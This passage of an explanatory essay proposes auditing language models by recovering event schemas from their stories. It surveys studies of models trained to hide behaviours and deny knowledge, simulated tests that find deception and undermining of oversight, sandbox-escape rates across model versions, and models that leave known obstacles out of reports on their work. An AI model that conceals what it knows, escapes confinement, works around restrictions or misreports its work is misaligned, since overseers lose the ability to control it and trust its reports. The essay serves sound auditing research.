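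The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. Two techniques worked best. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of the audited model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. In the other, which Marks and colleagues had introduced, the audited model wrote the user's next message instead of a reply. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and on the user's gender, where guessing would succeed half the time. Neither worked as well on the secret word. Information from the audited models' activations helped less.

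These models used knowledge that they denied having, so an auditor can't treat a refusal to describe part of an attack as evidence that the model lacks that knowledge. The result also gives some support to the idea behind schema recovery, that a model's continuations of a text can reveal what its direct answers do not. But in these experiments the auditor was looking for one word, one instruction or one of two genders, and an expectation about how a spill unfolds is much harder to recognise.

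### What sampled text revealed

*AuditBench* covers a wider range of hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, and trained each model not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 56 models. They then tested each model on 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

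The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and most set-ups gave it one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |
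| Chat, plus a text-sampling tool for which it wrote the prompts itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus the same kind of tool with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

Text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format, gave the best result, 58.0%. It is the method in *AuditBench* most similar to schema recovery, because the investigator reads many texts by one model and looks for what they have in common. The success of varied prompts is also a reason to sample accounts in several genres.

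However, most of the benefit came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where text completion with a helper model led to the right answer in more than 80% of runs. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training against confession, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sampled text may therefore reveal what a model has read about itself better than what it has learned by practice. A model trained to run valves in simulated plants could have acquired habits that do not appear in any account it writes.

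Investigators sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but investigators mistook it for a tendency to please the user. Another investigation was more successful. The model in that case gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and when it had to write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism. It had drawn a hypothesis from the model's text and confirmed it by testing the model's behaviour, and a recovered schema would have to be used in the same way.

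### Searching for behaviour and measuring it

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that starts from behaviour. A person writes a short instruction for a scenario, and an auditing model plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model can use. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 instructions, Petri found cases of deception, undermining of oversight and help with misuse. The behaviour is observed directly, but only in a simulation. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare models, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

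Some models that found wrongdoing in a fictional company's files tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the files said the act was harmless, as when a company wanted to hide that it was dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the models were partly following the structure of a story. If so, a schema recovered from their accounts of company scandals, in which dumping is followed by a cover-up and then disclosure, might have predicted what they did.

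This reading may be wrong. A company that hides a harmless act looks suspicious, so the models may have disbelieved the files. And the dramatic cues Anthropic added, such as a remark that the regulator must not find out, measurably affected only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. An easy first trial of the method would be to recover schemas from these models and test whether the schemas predict which harmless acts the models report.

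Petri relies on people for scenario ideas because Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from nothing. Recovered schemas could supply some of those ideas, but they could also narrow the search too much. In *AuditBench*, investigators who could read Petri's transcripts did slightly worse overall than those with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%), partly because they followed leads from the transcripts and explored less on their own.

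In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs once an auditor knows to look for it. Their tool takes a description of the behaviour, generates many scenarios that could bring it out, runs them and scores the results. To validate the tool, they used system prompts to give models ten odd traits, then compared them with the same models without those prompts. The tool separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

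The rates depend on the model that plays the user and the tools. GPT-5 barely brought out one of the traits in this role, while other models brought it out clearly. An auditor should therefore keep the simulating model fixed. Scenarios that sometimes produce a behaviour also give very different results when repeated. A plant controller's decisions about the valve could easily vary in this way, so the auditor should run each situation several times.

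### What developers' reports test

Developers publish a system card with each major model, summarising its tests. The tests for dangerous knowledge concern what people can do with the model's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about that model, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out the higher threshold for Mythos 5.1.

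Anthropic had teams of specialists write reports with help from the later Mythos 5.2, and had graders assess them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the available 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An event schema recovered from those reports might have looked complete, because a list of steps does not show whether any of them would work. Written plans, grades and participants' own estimates also do not show what anyone could have carried out.

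System cards report behavioural tests of a model's conduct and reviews of how it acts in use, and developers combine these with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for considering severe and widespread hidden misalignment very unlikely: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an examination of how the models in question were trained. Even a reliable schema method would add only a little to the first of these.

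### A protocol for a schema-based audit

None of the auditing exercises and tools above used event schema induction, so using recovered schemas in audits is a proposal. The following protocol is inferred from the evidence on schemas, beliefs and behaviour, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the claim, and decide in advance which results would count against it. "The model leaves the valve open more often when a delivery is due" is specific enough to test. "The model is unsafe in emergencies" is not.
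2. Collect accounts in several genres with the same settings. Keep the refusals and any drafts that a filter rejects.
3. Recover the schema, and record which accounts support each event and each arrow.
4. Test its stability by changing the wording, the characters and the opening situation. Discard any part that varies more between these versions than between two random halves of one sample.
5. Recover schemas from other models' accounts, and from this model's accounts of AI controllers in general. Any part that they all share says little about this model in particular.
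6. Find the branching points, where the accounts divide, and turn each into a behavioural test. Write down the predicted action before running it.

The first step matters because people can easily explain away a result afterwards. Thezvi makes this complaint about the biological thresholds, saying that scores rise with each model but it is unclear what score would have crossed a threshold.

In the invented accounts of a chemical spill, the fire breaks out only where nobody closes the valve, so whether someone closes it is a branching point. The auditor would look for earlier differences between the accounts where the valve is closed and those where it stays open. Perhaps it stays open when the alarm has recently given false warnings. The test would then put the model in charge of a simulated plant and vary only whether the alarm has recently given false warnings. If the model closes the valve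 equally often in both conditions, its accounts did not predict its behaviour here.

Predictions from the other schemas provide the baseline. If the model's own schema predicts its action correctly in 30 of 40 situations, and a different model's schema does so in 29, the auditor has learned something about AI controllers but almost nothing specific to this one. The auditor could also ask the model to predict its own action, which would take little extra work, although self-reports have mostly been no more accurate than this kind of baseline.

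How much an auditor needs to test depends on the claim. For claims about the model's guidance, a stable schema that differs from the emergency plan is enough to report as a finding. For claims about dangerous knowledge, the auditor should pass the recovered stages to specialists, who can test whether the model's help makes a difference. Only claims about the model's conduct require the behavioural tests.

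The final step is the least certain. Accounts may diverge at points that change the story, while the model's own behaviour depends on something no account mentions, such as the format of the sensor readings. The auditor should therefore also test some situations that the schema does not suggest. If the model misbehaves just as often in those, the schema did not help find the danger.

### Comparing two versions

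An auditor who has already examined one version of a model will want to know what has changed in the next. Suppose the operator closes the valve in 14 of 20 accounts by the old version and in 5 of 20 by the new one. The two-proportion test compares this difference with the variation that chance would produce if both versions had the same underlying rate, which it estimates from the pooled accounts as 19/40, or 0.475:

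$$z=\frac{0.70-0.25}{\sqrt{0.475\times 0.525\times\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}\right)}}\approx 2.85.$$

If the two versions wrote about the valve in the same way, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction (the p-value) would be about 0.004. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.010. If the auditor had chosen the valve in advance, this would be good evidence that the two versions write differently about it.

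But suppose the auditor compared 50 events and picked out the valve because it had changed most. Even if nothing had changed between the versions, 50 independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.004 or less about a fifth of the time. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.001. The valve's p-value of 0.004 is too high to pass. With 14 valve closings in the old version, the new version could have had at most three for the difference to pass.

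The versions may still differ even though the result missed the threshold, because the correction is strict, especially when events tend to occur together, and 20 accounts per version is a small sample. The best next step is to generate new accounts and test only the valve. Suppose the valve closes in 36 of 60 new accounts from one version and 21 of 60 from the other. The gap has shrunk from 45 to 25 percentage points, but some shrinkage is expected because the auditor picked the largest of 50 differences. The p-value is about 0.006, which is below the new threshold. That threshold is 0.05 because the auditor is now making only one comparison and chose it beforehand.

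The auditor also has to use the same prompts, settings and extraction tools for both versions. Even then, the texts may differ only in style. For example, if the new version writes shorter accounts, it may leave out the valve along with many other details. To check, the auditor can compare accounts of similar length.

Developers already compare how versions behave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%. With this many scenarios, chance cannot plausibly explain the fall from 21% to 3.1%, but it could easily explain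 the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested, so its rate in real use may not have fallen as far.

If a schema comparison had shown a similar change in how the versions write about escapes, it would have been useful mainly as an early sign, before anyone had built the scenarios. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. An auditor who relied on such a model's account of its own test run could miss what went wrong.

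### From the schema back to the texts

If a schema leads a company to refuse to let a model run its valves, the company should be able to see where each part of the schema came from. *SCOPE and SCION* describes one way to do this. SCION first collects candidate event types and roles from the source texts. A language model may then name, merge or remove candidates, but may not add any, and every item in the result must point to its evidence. The program logs the candidates it kept and merged, the model version and the settings.

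An auditor would have to extend this design to cover the order of events. Each arrow in the schema should list the accounts that contain both of the events it connects, and the sentences that show which came first. A reader of the schema from the 20 invented accounts could then see that no single account follows the schema's path from the alarm through the valve to the evacuation.

Links also help to catch errors made by the extraction models. Petri's judge has to quote passages from a conversation before summarising it, and Anthropic found that it invented far fewer details when it did this. A person can check a random sample of the links in a schema. If, for example, 12 of 100 links do not support the event they point to, the auditor should correct the extraction before drawing any conclusion from the counts.

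A correct link shows that the model wrote the sentence but not why, so the record should include the prompt.

### Publishing attack schemas

Auditors can usually publish an accident schema in full, along with its source texts. An attack schema is riskier because it combines steps from many texts into one ordered plan. Many attack schemas will contain only common knowledge, but the auditor may not be able to tell, so specialists should review them before anyone else sees them. The source texts may be even more dangerous, since they contain details that the schema leaves out. *SCOPE and SCION* warns of misuse in sensitive settings and recommends human review, but it also recommends tracking sources, which for an attack schema means keeping these texts.

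Developers already withhold details for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. It does not name the organisations affected, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it leaves out some details of each case. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

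An auditor could likewise publish the method, the number of accounts, the refusal rate and the stability results, and show how a schema is recovered, using an accident as the example. The auditor would share the attack schema and its sources only with the developer and vetted reviewers. Outsiders could not check the links themselves, but an independent reviewer could check a random sample and publish the error rate.

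The behavioural tests also need protection, even when they concern only accidents. If the auditor publishes every control-room situation, later models may close the valve because the situations were in their training data. Publishing a few examples and keeping the rest private would let others judge the tests while keeping the unpublished ones usable on later models.
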